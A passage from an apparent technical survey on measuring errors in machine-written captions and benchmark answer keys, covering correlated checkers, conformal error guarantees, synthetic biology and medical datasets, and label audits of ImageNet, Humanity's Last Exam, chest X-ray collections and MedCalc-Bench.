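| MedXpertQA-MM | 0.40 | −0.15 to 0.95 |

On VQA-Med, the system corrected 4.44% of the questions that the majority vote got wrong, which must be at least 18 questions. The net gain was only about six, so the system must also have replaced at least 12 correct answers with wrong ones.

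Weak checks explain much of this. The visual judgements of single claims scored only 0.50–0.54 at separating correct from wrong answers, where 0.5 is no better than chance. Zhang and colleagues estimated these values on the final test questions, so the gains may be slightly overstated.

Choosing among sampled answers also fails when none of them is correct. On MedXpertQA-MM, the majority answer was wrong on 1,333 questions, and for 706 of these none of the 16 answers was correct. With five options per question, 16 independent random guesses would include the correct option 97% of the time. The model's answers included it on only 65% of all questions, which shows how often the model repeats the same mistakes.

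### Why a second filter may add little

Developers can chain checkers, hoping each will catch what the previous one missed. Under the passed-output formula, this looks very effective if the checkers err independently. The table adds a second checker to the caption example. This checker always rejects 10% of the remaining correct outputs, but the share of remaining errors it catches varies.

| Remaining errors that the second checker catches | Passed outputs that are wrong | All outputs discarded |
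|---|---|---|
| No second checker | 2.4% | 17.0% |
| 80%, as if independent | 0.5% | 26.7% |
| 30% | 1.9% | 25.7% |
| 10% | 2.4% | 25.3% |
| 0% | 2.7% | 25.1% |

A second checker lowers the error rate only if, among the outputs that passed the first, it rejects a larger share of the wrong ones than of the correct ones. If it misses exactly the same errors as the first, it removes only correct outputs and raises the error rate. This problem cannot be detected from the second checker's overall sensitivity, because a checker can catch 80% of all errors and none of those that the first one missed.

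The same problem affects a single checker whose sensitivity was measured on other models' errors. Jin and colleagues' results suggest that a model checking its own output would perform worse than such a test predicts.

Different models share errors too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that language models often choose the same wrong answer, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) finds that two kinds of judge tend to fail on the same items, so using one after the other gains little. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) adds that looking for contradictions does not expose a shared error that is internally consistent. These studies mainly concern text, but shared errors would also limit how much voting helps among vision-language models, such as those in the HalluCXR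 ensemble.

Checkers that use different evidence should be less likely to miss the same errors. For example, a species database does not depend on interpreting the photograph, and a measuring tool does not depend on the wording of a report. These checkers can still share some errors with the model. Haze that hides the carina, for instance, makes a film hard to interpret for both the measuring tool and the report-writing model.

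### Abstention and promised error rates

A system can also withhold an answer, or part of one, when a score suggests that it is unreliable. Conformal methods use labelled calibration cases to set the threshold and promise that the average error will stay below a chosen level, α. One common rule applies to error measures between 0 and 1 that never rise as the threshold becomes stricter. It picks the most lenient threshold that satisfies

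(nR + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α

where n is the number of calibration cases and R is their average error. The added 1 allows for a future case that is entirely wrong. With 400 cases and α at 10%, the average error on the calibration cases can be at most 9.8%.

*IntroConformal* (2026) applies this approach to the separate claims in a model's response. Its target is

E[false claims kept / all claims kept] ≤ α

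where E is the average over responses, and a response with no claims left counts as having no error. Suppose the system deletes every claim from half the responses, and a fifth of the claims in each of the others are false. The average is 10%, so the system meets a 10% target, although a fifth of what users read is false.

A filter with a strict factuality target can remove much of a model's output. In *Towards Statistical Factuality Guarantee for Large Vision-Language Models* (2025), 87.8% of responses from LLaVA-1.5 contained an error, so the filter deleted many claims and often abstained. GPT-4o-mini made fewer errors and needed much less filtering.

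Some methods keep more of the output. *CARE* (2026), a system for medical summaries, flags doubtful sentences for review instead of discarding the whole draft. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) describes an earlier method that makes a claim less specific until it meets the target, much as a model that identifies species can answer with the genus.

The promise also depends on what counts as an error. *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (2026) applies abstention to MIMIC-CXR reports and judges them by comparing 14 labels with those from the radiologist's report. *A Clinical Evaluation of Conformal Prediction for Chest Radiograph Report Generation* (Kontogeorgis, Krezer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such labels reflect clinical judgement. Radiologists compared 970 machine-written reports with the X-rays and found 39.4%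 acceptable. A widely used score based on the labels did not correlate positively with their ratings (−0.13, where 1 is perfect agreement). The correlation was 0.70 for GREEN, a score that counts clinically significant errors.

Kontogeorgis and colleagues then tested methods that return a set of reports and are designed to guarantee that at least one is acceptable in a target share of cases, here 70%. After calibration with the labels, one method, CLM, reached 75–76% by the radiologists' standard, but only by returning nearly all ten available reports. Another, SCOPE-Gen, returned about five and fell slightly short, at 67–68%. With either method, a doctor would still have to find the acceptable report. When the researchers calibrated CLM with the radiologists' ratings instead, they found a workable threshold in at most six of 100 attempts.

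All these guarantees depend on later cases resembling the calibration cases. Where 10% of outputs are wrong, the checker with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity meets a target of at most 5% wrong among the outputs it passes. At a hospital where 30% are wrong, 8.7% of the passed outputs would be wrong, even if the checker worked equally well there. CheXagent's false-alarm rates varied across collections, which suggests that such differences are realistic.

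Even when the cases match, the guarantee applies only to the average error rate. A system that misnames 1% of common moths and 60% of rare ones still meets a 5% error target if rare moths make up 5% of the photographs.

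## Audits of machine-written datasets

Developers use many machine-written descriptions to train other models instead of showing them to readers. If a description includes a wing spot that the moth does not have, the error can influence how the trained model handles later photographs. Developers check samples of these datasets, but a check can show that the descriptions are useful, or better than others, without showing how many are false.

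### Why models write the descriptions

Biologists and volunteers have named the organisms in millions of photographs, but few of the photographs have descriptions of what they show. A model trained on names alone may learn the wrong cue, such as associating a duck's name with water if most photographs of that duck include water. A caption that mentions the duck's green head can help the model associate the name with the bird instead.

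Medicine has a similar gap. Hospital reports describe many X-rays, but many other public images have only a label such as "Pneumonia: Positive".

In *BIOCAP*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025) filled the gap in biology by having InternVL3, a vision-language model with 38 billion parameters, caption about 10 million images from the TreeOfLife-10M collection. The work took 12 processors about 30 hours. A biologist spending one minute on each image would need about 80 working years.

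BioCAP, a contrastive image-text model that extends BioCLIP, was trained on the captions and the species names. A false caption can change which images and words the model treats as similar, but it cannot reappear as a false sentence because BioCAP does not generate text.

### Supplying the caption writer with biology

A vision-language model got the colours of a Calliope hummingbird wrong when given only the image. Zhang and colleagues therefore added two kinds of context to the prompt, much as a retrieval system does.

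The first was text from Wikipedia. A program looked up each scientific name and confirmed that the page matched the full classification. One language model then checked whether the text described the organism's appearance, and a larger one copied out the relevant parts. Species pages supplied descriptions for 109,482 species, and genus pages were used for another 12,761.

Together these cover 30% of the species and 52% of the images. The share of images is higher because well-known species have more photographs. The genus text is a reasonable fallback, since species in a genus share most of their features, but it is least likely to contain the features an expert needs to tell a species from its closest relatives.

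The second kind of context was a set of example captions. Google's Gemini Deep Research proposed up to six for each of 347 taxonomic classes, such as mammals or insects. Two evaluators trained in both biology and computer science compared them with photographs and public sources and kept at most three per class, 896 in total. For the 70% of species without Wikipedia text, these examples were the only added context. They show the model what a good caption looks like but contain few facts about any particular species, because all the species in a class, such as the insects, share the same three or fewer examples.

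The prompt also included the species name and an instruction to mention only visible traits. This context should reduce factual errors about the species, but it could cause errors about what the photograph shows. A model that has just processed a description of a moth's proboscis may mention the proboscis even when it isn't visible. Where the sexes look different, the model also has to recognise which one is in the photograph. The text for the painted bunting, for example, describes both a green female and a male with a blue head and red underparts.

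Even the captions that the paper presents as good examples contain some errors. The caption for rattlesnake mannagrass, a wetland grass, ends with the stray text "sci.txt: a photo of Glyceria canadensis".

### What better captions changed

Zhang and colleagues tested several kinds of text by training a separate model on each, using a smaller set of about a million images. The table shows how often each model identified the species and how often it ranked the right expert description of a photograph in its top ten.

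| Text added to the species names | Species identified | Right description in top ten |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.2% | 30.5% |
| A sentence from Wikipedia | 30.0% | 47.2% |
| Plain captions | 27.0% | 26.7% |
| Captions that focus on traits | 30.8% | 44.6% |
| The same, with format examples | 31.8% | 47.5% |
| The same, with examples and Wikipedia text | 33.8% | 54.7% |

Plain captions made the model worse than no captions. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to inaccurate descriptions, but the plain prompt also differed from the others. It asked only for a short description of the image, without giving the species name or mentioning traits. For a white-eared honeyeater, the resulting caption described a small bird with green feathers and a white patch, which is vague but not false. Training on captions that fit many birds may make it harder for the model to distinguish species. The fall of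 3.2 points therefore combines the effects of false and vague captions. Researchers could separate these effects by inserting known errors into otherwise identical captions.

In the main experiment, which used all 10 million images, the full captions raised average accuracy on ten species tests from 37.6% to 46.4%. Training for twice as long on names alone did not produce a similar gain.

However, the usefulness of captions in training is a poor guide to their accuracy. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues first gave captions only to species with Wikipedia text, then added captions for the rest. The added captions were written with less context and so probably contained more errors, yet the models' accuracy rose from 46.6% to 48.8% on species without Wikipedia text and from 38.6% to 45.3% on species with it. The effect of caption type also depends on the test, since it made little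 difference when the models received one or five labelled photographs of each species.

### Why a noisy caption can harm training

Zhang and colleagues support their explanation with a simple mathematical model. It represents the image vector x and the caption vector c as

x = Az* + Gε + ηₓ

c = Bz* + Dε + η_c

Here z* is the true traits of the species, and ε is the circumstances of the photograph, such as light and pose. The two η terms are independent random noise. The matrices A and B determine how strongly the traits affect the image and the caption, respectively, and G and D do the same for the circumstances.

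Contrastive training strengthens whatever the image and its caption have in common. If the traits and circumstances are independent and have unit variance, the covariance between the two vectors is

Σ = ABᵀ + GDᵀ

where ᵀ marks a transposed matrix. The first term comes from the traits and the second from the circumstances. Suppose the evening sun makes a white egret look orange, and the caption calls the bird orange. The caption now depends on the light, so D is not zero, and training rewards the model for encoding the light.

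In one dimension, let traits and light affect the image equally, so that A = G = 1. For a careful caption with B = 0.8 and D = 0.1, light contributes 0.1/0.9, or 11%, of the covariance. For a careless caption with B = 0.4 and D = 0.6, light contributes 60%.

The equation also shows which errors this argument leaves out. Random mistakes belong to η_c, which does not appear in the covariance, so they make training noisier but do not pull it in a particular direction. A consistent mistake can even help the model identify species. If every caption for one beetle species wrongly mentioned "red legs", the phrase would still distinguish that species from others, so it would count towards B. BioCAP might then identify the beetle more reliably, but a biologist who used it to search for red-legged beetles would get the wrong ones.

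The same applies to a trait that is true of the species but hidden in the photograph. Mentioning it in a caption is ungrounded but can still improve classification, so a gain in accuracy cannot replace a direct check of the captions.

### Choosing the best of three captions

Zhang and colleagues asked 16 people, one ecologist and 15 computer science students, to judge the captions for 200 images, each from a different taxonomic class. Each image had three captions, shown in random order: a plain one, one that focused on traits, and one written with the full context. Two evaluators compared the captions for each image and chose the best on four criteria, including groundedness.

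| Criterion | Plain | Trait-focused | Full context | Evaluators agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groundedness | 5.7% | 11.9% | 82.4% | 66.5% |
| Specificity | 10.3% | 8.9% | 80.8% | 64.7% |
| Completeness | 5.1% | 7.6% | 87.3% | 78.8% |
| Clarity | 5.1% | 5.7% | 89.2% | 80.0% |

The evaluators chose the full captions far more often, but they disagreed about groundedness on a third of the images. If the win rates and the agreement rates cover the same images, both evaluators chose the full caption for about 66% of them.

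Most of the evaluators were also not biologists. A student can see whether a flower is yellow, but one caption says a snail shell has "a pale, open umbilicus", the hollow on the underside around which the shell coils. Someone who doesn't know the term cannot tell whether the photograph shows it. If the evaluators shared the work equally, the ecologist judged only about 25 images.

A larger problem is that a win rate does not measure error. The full caption would win every comparison if it always contained one false trait and each rival contained two. It would also win them all if all three captions were always true and the evaluators preferred the most detailed one. The evaluators had no way to answer that all three were wrong, or that all three were right.

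The study therefore supports the claim that added context improves captions, but the share of captions in the dataset that are still false is unknown. If it were 5%, about 480,000 captions would be wrong.

Biologists could have used the same 200 images to produce an estimate accurate to within several percentage points by marking each claim as supported, contradicted or not visible. The results would need reweighting, because taking one image from each class gives an obscure group of worms as much weight as the insects. Zhang and colleagues warn that captions may be inaccurate and recommend them only as research tools.

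### Checks on medical collections

Developers of medical models have used other kinds of check. The table compares four collections.

| Collection | Who checked | Items checked | Result given |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioCAP captions | One ecologist and 15 students | 200 images | Win rate of 82.4% for groundedness |
| UniMedVL-5M | Five medical experts | 200 samples | Mean quality of at least 0.85 |
| Lingshu's long captions | Doctors | Pilot batches of unstated size | Approval to proceed |
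| MedXIAOHE's captions | Human annotators, then an automatic scorer | A subset of unstated size | No error rate |

In *UniMedVL*, Ning, Li and colleagues (2026) assembled UniMedVL-5M, a dataset of about 5.6 million items, from existing collections. To filter it, they had a medical model, MedGemma-27B, write five captions for each image. They compared the original text with these captions, added a score for how well the text matched the image, and kept the top-scoring half. The filter removes many mismatched pairs, but it favours text that resembles MedGemma's own captions, so it may keep errors that MedGemma shares and discard correct descriptions of findings that MedGemma misses.

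Five experts then rated 200 samples on seven criteria, including factual accuracy and completeness. Six of the criteria used a scale from 0 to 5, so the reported mean of 0.85 makes sense only if the researchers rescaled the scores, which they do not explain. If 1 is the maximum, every item in the dataset could have small flaws, or 85% could equally be perfect and 15% (840,000 items) worthless. Ning and colleagues note that the audit does not guarantee an error-free dataset.

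For the medical model Lingshu, Xu, Chan and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o more evidence to work from. GPT-4o first described each image using human labels and, where available, boxes around the diseased area. It then described the image again without the boxes, following doctors' advice about what to look for. Finally, it merged the two descriptions, favoring the first where they conflicted.

This design ties the main finding to a human label, but the second description can include details the labels don't cover. One published caption for a brain scan reports a meningioma, a tumour of the brain's lining, and adds that the brain's folds appear normal and that there are no other abnormalities. A label that names the tumour supports only the report of a meningioma.

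Xu and colleagues had doctors review small batches of captions and revised the prompts until the doctors approved. GPT-4o then produced about 100,000 captions. The researchers do not report how many captions the doctors read or what share they found wrong. A review of small batches can also miss problems that appear only in the full run, when the model captions rarer diseases and poorer images.

GPT-4o also wrote step-by-step reasoning for questions whose answers were already known, and then checked whether the reasoning was consistent with the answer. An invented finding that leads to the right answer would pass this check. Xu and colleagues accept that some of the reasoning may be after-the-fact justification, and do not treat it as verified by experts.

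They also analyse data quality separately, using length, logical complexity, the density of medical vocabulary and the variety of terms. None of the four reflects correctness, so a fluent, detailed report of a pleural effusion on a normal film could score well on all of them.

Removing the synthetic image data from the last stage of training lowered Lingshu's accuracy on OmniMedVQA, a broad test of medical images, from 82.9% to 71.6%. It made almost no difference on PMC-VQA. As with BioCAP, the data improve accuracy on some tests, but these results do not show how many of the descriptions are true.

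*MedXIAOHE* (2026) describes a medical model from ByteDance. To produce its image captions, a model drafts each one from the text that accompanies the image online. The system then looks up the diseases and drugs in the draft, suggests corrections and rewrites it. Because checking every caption by hand would cost too much, people marked the errors in a sample, including omissions and wrong identifications. ByteDance used these marks to train an automatic scorer that filters the rest.

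The account of the filter doesn't include an error rate for the captions before or after filtering. The marked sample could have provided the rate before filtering, and a second sample, drawn from the captions that passed, would have provided the residual error rate.

*MedXIAOHE* reports precision and recall above 95% for labels that physicians assigned and senior experts corrected. Those figures don't cover the next step, in which language models wrote questions and answers from the labels and could have introduced new errors. One of the later checks has a medical model answer each question several times, and keeps the question if at least one answer matches the label. With four options and eight random guesses, 90% of questions would pass, whether the label was right or wrong.

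Another part of the pipeline comes close to instructing the model to fabricate. A language model receives structured findings, such as the location and severity of a disease, and is told to write a detailed report describing how they look. It has to base any visual detail missing from the input on how such findings usually look, much as models describe X-rays they were never given. Human annotators review the results, but the description of the pipeline does not include how many they correct.

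### Errors inherited from older collections

New datasets often reuse material from older ones. UniMedVL-5M includes 204,000 items from PMC-VQA, a set of questions about medical images, and 385,000 from PubMedVision, which derives captions and questions from medical papers. Lingshu's training data include material from both, and from LLaVA-Med's training data. Xu and colleagues attribute LLaVA-Med's limited performance to low-quality, noisy data from PubMed, the index of medical papers.

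An error in one of these sources can therefore reach several models. Doctors who review only the newly written captions will miss it. Shared sources may also help explain why different models make the same mistakes.

### Counting false details and following them into trained models

Absolute error rates are available for some collections of general images. *Low-hallucination Synthetic Captions for Large-Scale Vision-Language Model Pre-training* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compared 1,000 captions from each of three collections. GPT-4o split every caption into visual details and judged whether each was a hallucination.

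| Collection | Details per caption | False details | Captions with at least one false detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| CapsFusion-120M | 2.6 | 14.0% | 27.7% |
| Recap-DataComp-1B | 7.0 | 24.9% | 70.3% |
| Hunyuan-Recap100M | 8.1 | 4.2% | 22.1% |

The last collection, Hunyuan-Recap100M, is the researchers' own. Its share of flawed captions is only slightly lower than CapsFusion-120M's, but its share of false details is less than a third as high, because its captions contain three times as many details. An error rate is therefore hard to interpret unless it specifies whether it counts captions or details. Even at the lower caption error rate, about 22 million of the collection's 100 million captions would contain something false.

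These rates depend on GPT-4o's judgement, and GPT-4o also wrote the first captions used to train the Hunyuan captioning model. People reviewed those captions and kept 43,408, but GPT-4o could still miss the kinds of errors it tends to make. It could also flag correct details, as the judge model did in the study by Ahmed and colleagues.

Zhang, Zeng and colleagues also trained the same type of vision-language model on 20 million captions from different sources and tested what it wrote. They used two of the collections above and captions from the standard version of Qwen2-VL-7B, the model they had improved to produce their own captions.

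| Source of training captions | Training captions with a false detail | Trained model's captions with a false detail | The same, after further tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recap-DataComp-1B | 70.3% | 66.2% | 56.4% |
| Standard Qwen2-VL-7B | 51.7% | 34.9% | 33.8% |
| Hunyuan-Recap100M | 22.1% | 26.1% | 28.1% |

Models trained on cleaner captions also wrote cleaner captions. Tuning all three models further on the same additional data narrowed the differences but did not remove them. The columns are not directly comparable because the tests used different images. For example, the rate for the standard Qwen model comes from a separate test set.

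The model trained on Recap-DataComp-1B also had different training images, so its high error rate may not be due to the captions alone. The comparison between the two Qwen-based sources is more informative but still imperfect, because the improved captions had fewer errors and also contained more knowledge, such as the names of places and people from the text that accompanied the images.

GPT-4o can probably judge whether a general photograph contains a bicycle better than whether a beetle in a specialist one has hairs on its legs. The experiment still shows how easily a developer could overlook the effect. The rate of flawed captions before further tuning differed by almost nine percentage points between models trained on the two Qwen-based sources, while average scores on the 14 other tests differed by half a point.

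## Audits of benchmark answer keys

A benchmark's answer key can contain false statements, which distort the measured hallucination rate. If a key records pneumonia on a chest X-ray of clear lungs, a model that correctly reports clear lungs loses a point for an omission, while a model that invents the pneumonia gains one.

Errors in an answer key can reverse the ranking of two models. If 100 of a benchmark's 1,000 listed answers are wrong, a model that is always right scores 90%. A model that answers the other 900 questions correctly and repeats 60 of the key's errors scores 96%, although at most 94% of its answers are true. This could happen if the second model was trained on data with the same errors, such as labels produced by the same software.

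### Why the items that models fail collect wrong labels

Developers often make a benchmark harder by keeping only the items that current models get wrong. But a correct answer is also marked wrong when the key is wrong, so this filter keeps mislabelled images along with hard ones. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, measured the effect on 50,000 ImageNet photographs. The images are general rather than specialist, but two separate groups have relabelled all of them.

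Annotators for the ReImageNet relabelling drew a box around every noticeable object and named it. Annotators for the other relabelling, ReaL, accepted or rejected labels that models had proposed. Guo mainly used ReImageNet and counted an original label as wrong if its class was not among the boxed objects. Of the 48,912 images with a definite annotation, 11.1% had a wrong original label.

Guo then ran 103 image classifiers, which choose from ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The 66 classifiers in the main group, all trained on ImageNet labels, failed on the same 1,892 images. Of the 1,833 of these images that had a definite annotation, 61% had a wrong label.

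A simple relation connects these numbers:

θ = πc/f

Here π is the share of wrong labels in the whole set, and θ is their share among the images the screen keeps. The screen keeps a share f of all images and a share c of the wrongly labelled ones. With π = 11.1%, θ = 61% and f = 1,833/48,912 (3.7%), c is about 21%. The same figures imply that the screen kept only 1.6% of the correctly labelled images.

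The table applies the relation to milder screens as well. The last two columns are approximate.

| Images kept | Share of all images | Wrong labels among them | Wrongly labelled images kept | Correctly labelled images kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 11.1% | 100% | 100% |
| One standard classifier fails | 23.5% | 27.6% | 59% | 19% |
| At least 40 of 66 fail | 14.6% | 38% | 50% | 10% |
| At least 50 of 66 fail | 11.5% | 42% | 44% | 7% |
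| All 66 fail | 3.7% | 61% | 21% | 2% |

For 71% of the images on which all 66 classifiers were marked wrong, at least one had named something that the annotators did find in the picture. Only 11% were correctly labelled pictures of a single object that no classifier recognised, which are the images a developer hopes to collect.

The same arithmetic applies to an unscreened benchmark, because a model's apparent errors are also a set of failed items. Guo found that wrong labels made up 18% of the apparent errors of AlexNet, an old classifier, and 42% of those of the most accurate classifier. Suppose 5% of the labels in a species benchmark are wrong and models never give the same wrong answers. Wrong labels would then account for about 7% of the apparent errors of a model that can name 27% of the organisms, as the best one in Bio-VQA did, and about half of those of a model that can name 95%.

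### Where the prediction failed

Guo fitted a curve to these results. Each time the number of kept images halves, the share of wrong labels rises by a factor of about 1.4. The curve's predictions for screens built from two other groups of classifiers were off by an average of 2.4 percentage points.

The curve's prediction was far too high for the screen used to build ImageNet-A, a well-known set of hard photographs. When Guo reran that screen on ImageNet, the curve predicted that 60.4% of the selected images would have wrong labels, but the measured share was 24.1%. The screen lets the classifier choose among only 200 of the 1,000 classes. This removes many possible confusions for correctly and wrongly labelled images alike, so the screen keeps few images without concentrating the wrong labels. With all 1,000 classes allowed, the measured share was 28%, within 4 points of the curve's prediction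 for that version.

The labels in the released ImageNet-A seem to be no worse than ImageNet's. A volunteer checked 200 ImageNet-A images and found a wrong label on 10% of the 140 that were clear enough to judge. Depending on the 60 unclear images, the true share for all 200 could be between 7% and 37%. ImageNet-A's developers had people select clear photographs after the screening, which may have removed many bad labels. Guo's rerun did not include that step.

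On ImageNet-V2, a newer set of photographs, the curve instead predicted too few wrong labels. Among images that all 66 classifiers failed, it predicted that 46% had wrong labels, but Guo measured 67%. A developer with a new collection therefore needs to check a sample of the kept images instead of relying on the curve.

### What corrected labels change

Guo found that correcting the labels in ImageNet-Hard, another benchmark built from model failures, moved models in the top ten by at most two places. In the original key, 32% of the photographs taken from ImageNet had no correct label. When only classes that annotators had found in the picture counted as correct, the most accurate model's score rose from 64.3% to 65.3%. The rise was small because the model gained credit for 26% of the answers originally marked wrong but lost it for 13% of those marked right, which had named things that were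 not in the picture.

The error rate can change much more. Guo took the 5,735 images that at least 50 of the 66 classifiers had misclassified, and picked out the 444 that both relabellings confirmed as showing only the labelled object. Another 36 models averaged 22% accuracy on all 5,735 images and 44% on the 444 confirmed ones. Wrong labels explain only part of this gap, since pictures of a single object are also easier to classify.

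### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert questions from many fields, is also built from questions that models got wrong. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), by the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and a large group of contributors, reports that the organisers logged more than 70,000 attempts to submit a question. About 13,000 questions that the leading models of the time failed to answer correctly went on to human review.

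If each attempt was a separate question, f, the share of questions that defeated the models, was about 18.6%. If 5% of the submitted answers were wrong and all of those questions defeated the models, 27% of the answers that reached the reviewers (0.05/0.186) would have been wrong.

According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, experts reviewing the benchmark's questions spent only a few minutes on each and did not have to check the answer fully. The article reports that FutureHouse, which builds AI tools for science, found incorrect or misleading answers to about 29% of the biology and chemistry questions. Scale AI's own check put the rate at 18%.

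In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed the whole exam with the help of experts and models. They confirmed 668 questions, corrected 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Some of the corrections changed only the wording or the explanation, not the answer. Among the biology and medicine questions that did not pass the first review, 38.2% had a wrong answer.

On the text-only questions, the corrections raised the accuracy of seven models by about 8 to 12 percentage points and did not change their ranking except to break a tie. Part of the gain may be circular, because Zhai and colleagues used answers from leading models to find errors and suggest repairs. A mistake those models share could therefore have entered the new key.

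About 14% of the exam's questions need an image. Zhai and colleagues reviewed these too, but there seems to be no published error rate for them. The Center for AI Safety now maintains a corrected version, HLE-Rolling. Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* page presents it as a replacement for the original once models reach the "noise ceiling", the highest score possible with a flawed answer key.

### Radiologists and public X-ray labels

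Many chest X-ray benchmarks, including HalluCXR, rely on labels that the CheXpert software extracted from radiologists' reports. For *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (Rafferty and Rajan, 2025), two radiologists checked such labels on 120 images from MIMIC-CXR and 120 from the CheXpert collection. The table shows how often each radiologist agreed with the label.

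| Label | MIMIC-CXR, radiologist 1 | MIMIC-CXR, radiologist 2 | CheXpert, radiologist 1 | CheXpert, radiologist 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No finding | 85% | 80% | 85% | 75% |
| Enlarged heart | 80% | 95% | 50% | 65% |
| Pleural effusion | 55% | 70% | 70% | 65% |
| Pneumonia | 45% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Pneumothorax | 30% | 40% | 20% | 40% |
| Lung cancer | 15% | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| All | 52% | 59% | 49% | 50% |

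Both radiologists agreed with fewer than 60% of the labels, but this rate doesn't apply to the collections as a whole, because the sample had 20 images for each label regardless of how common the label was. Normal films, which had some of the most reliable labels, are much more common than the rest in MIMIC-CXR. Weighting each label by its frequency in the larger set of films that Rafferty and Rajan used elsewhere in the study raises agreement to 69% and 73% for MIMIC-CXR, and to 55% and 57% for CheXpert. Part of the problem with lung cancer came from the study itself. Rafferty and Rajan treated the original label, "lung lesion", as cancer on a radiologist's advice, although not every lesion is cancer.

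Much of the remaining disagreement is plain error. In one case, the report found nothing to suggest pneumonia, but the software recorded pneumonia. Rafferty and Rajan compared the disputed labels with the original reports, which supported the radiologists in 61 of 74 cases from MIMIC-CXR and 64 of 70 from CheXpert. (The paper gives the number of disputed MIMIC-CXR images as 71, but its categories add up to 74.)

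Some of the disagreement reflects uncertainty that a single image cannot resolve. The two radiologists disagreed with each other on about 20% of the images in each collection. In most of these cases, one accepted the label and the other saw nothing abnormal or could not make out the finding. A pneumothorax can be hard to see in a frontal view, and whoever wrote the original report may have had a side view, earlier films and the patient's history. The labels most likely to be wrong are those that both radiologists rejected, on roughly a third of the MIMIC-CXR images and two-fifths of the CheXpert images.

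These errors can inflate a model's fabrication rate. The radiologists rejected 15–20% of the "no finding" labels in MIMIC-CXR. If the same share of HalluCXR's 153 films labelled normal were mislabelled, 23 to 31 of them would show an abnormality, and the benchmark would count a correct report of that abnormality as a fabrication.

### A key written with a language model

MedCalc-Bench is a text benchmark in which a model calculates medical scores, such as a patient's risk of bleeding, from clinical notes. GPT-4 extracted the relevant facts from the notes for the answer key, and a script did the calculation. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (Ye, Tawfik and colleagues, 2025) audited the benchmark's 1,047 test answers.

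Gemini 2.5 Pro, with web search and a calculator program, worked out each answer five times without access to the original. A new answer was generally accepted if at least four attempts agreed, which gave answers to 887 questions. The new answer differed from the key by more than 5% on 220 of these. For another 66, Gemini's answer was that the notes did not allow a valid calculation. In one case, GPT-4 seems to have confused albumin with haemoglobin. In another, the question asked for a correction for high blood sugar in a patient whose blood sugar was low.

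Three physicians then worked out the answers to 50 questions, one physician per question. Their answers matched the new key on 37 questions and the original key on 10. Ye and colleagues chose these questions from the cases where the two keys differed most, so the original key's 20% agreement does not apply to the whole benchmark.

The paper concludes that at least 27% of the original answers are probably wrong or impossible to calculate. The true share could be lower, because the new answers disagreed with the physicians on 13 of the 50 questions in the physicians' sample. If the original answer was wrong in 80% of all 286 disputed cases, as it was in that sample, those errors would make up 22% of the test set. Errors among the 160 questions without a new answer would raise that figure.

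Four leading models scored 16–23 points higher on the new key. Some of this gain could come from errors the models share with Gemini. The original key also rewarded fabrication on questions with no valid answer, since a model could earn points only by giving a number.

Ye and colleagues also trained two copies of a small model, one on the old key and one on the new key. On the physicians' 50 questions, the copy trained on the new key averaged 51.9% and the copy trained on the old key averaged 38.4%. The gap was 8.7 points on all 887 questions, but that comparison also used the new key for grading.

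### Disagreement as a limit on any key

Careful checking cannot resolve every disagreement over labels. If two radiologists disagree on 20% of yes-or-no labels, an answer key can match only one of them in each disputed case, so its average agreement with the two cannot exceed 1 − 0.20/2, or 90%. If one model scores 91% on such a key and another scores 94%, the difference may only reflect which radiologist's labels each model's answers match more closely.

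The same problem affects VQA v2, a benchmark of questions about everyday photographs. It collects ten human answers to each question and uses the most common one as the key. Guo found that for 19% of the sampled questions, fewer than half of the ten people had given the official answer. The share was 66% among the questions that six vision-language models all failed. These official answers are disputed rather than proven wrong, but scoring against them counts every different answer as a mistake.

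People also disagree about which words in an answer are hallucinated. In *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?*, Mickus, Savelli and colleagues (2026) had three annotators mark the hallucinations in each of 20,000 texts about general images. In one text, a model wrote that a black sheep was grazing. One annotator marked the whole response, another marked two passages and the third marked four.

The annotators agreed most on mistakes people had written on purpose and least on a random sample of model outputs. A benchmark of deliberate errors can therefore have a more consistent answer key than one of ordinary outputs, but it cannot measure how often models hallucinate in practice.

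### Specialist image benchmarks

There seems to be no published audit of the answer keys of VQA-RAD, PathVQA or PMC-VQA, three common tests of medical vision-language models. The error rate of the iNaturalist labels used in species benchmarks is also unclear. Such errors matter most when methods differ only slightly. *Best-of-Evidence* gained only about half a point on PathVQA and PMC-VQA, and errors in 1% of an answer key would affect more questions than that.

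Developers of some newer benchmarks report other kinds of checks. *MedXpertQA* (2025) lists errors that experts found and corrected before release, including inconsistent information in 217 questions in the part with images. The list does not show how many errors the experts missed. For *Aloe-Vision* (2026), experts removed three of 108 questions as ambiguous. They removed a question only if at least two of them objected, so for the questions that had only two reviewers, both had to object.

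*MedBenchAgent* (2026) audits 16,248 questions that a program built from collections of medical images. The audit tests whether each question and answer match the annotations in the source collection. If the original annotator marked the wrong structure, a question that repeats the mistake will pass. The audit is also not designed to find questions that a model can answer without the image, which need a separate test.

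In *MedQA-MM* (2026), two senior clinicians and a medically trained annotator reviewed 70 model answers that had been marked wrong. They attributed 36 to a failure to read the image or to reason about it. The other 34 involved faulty questions or data, problems with the response or its scoring, or misleading shortcuts. Because the sample contained only answers marked wrong, the reviewers could not find cases where the model and the key made the same mistake. To find those, an auditor would also have to check answers marked right.

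## Estimating the residual error rate from samples and imperfect judges

People checked samples of the machine-written text for BioCAP, UniMedVL-5M and MedXIAOHE, but none of the three projects published the share that was still false. An auditor can estimate that share by drawing items at random and having experts mark each one right or wrong. A judge model can then mark many more items, provided the auditor measures the judge's mistakes and corrects for them.

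### What a random audit can show

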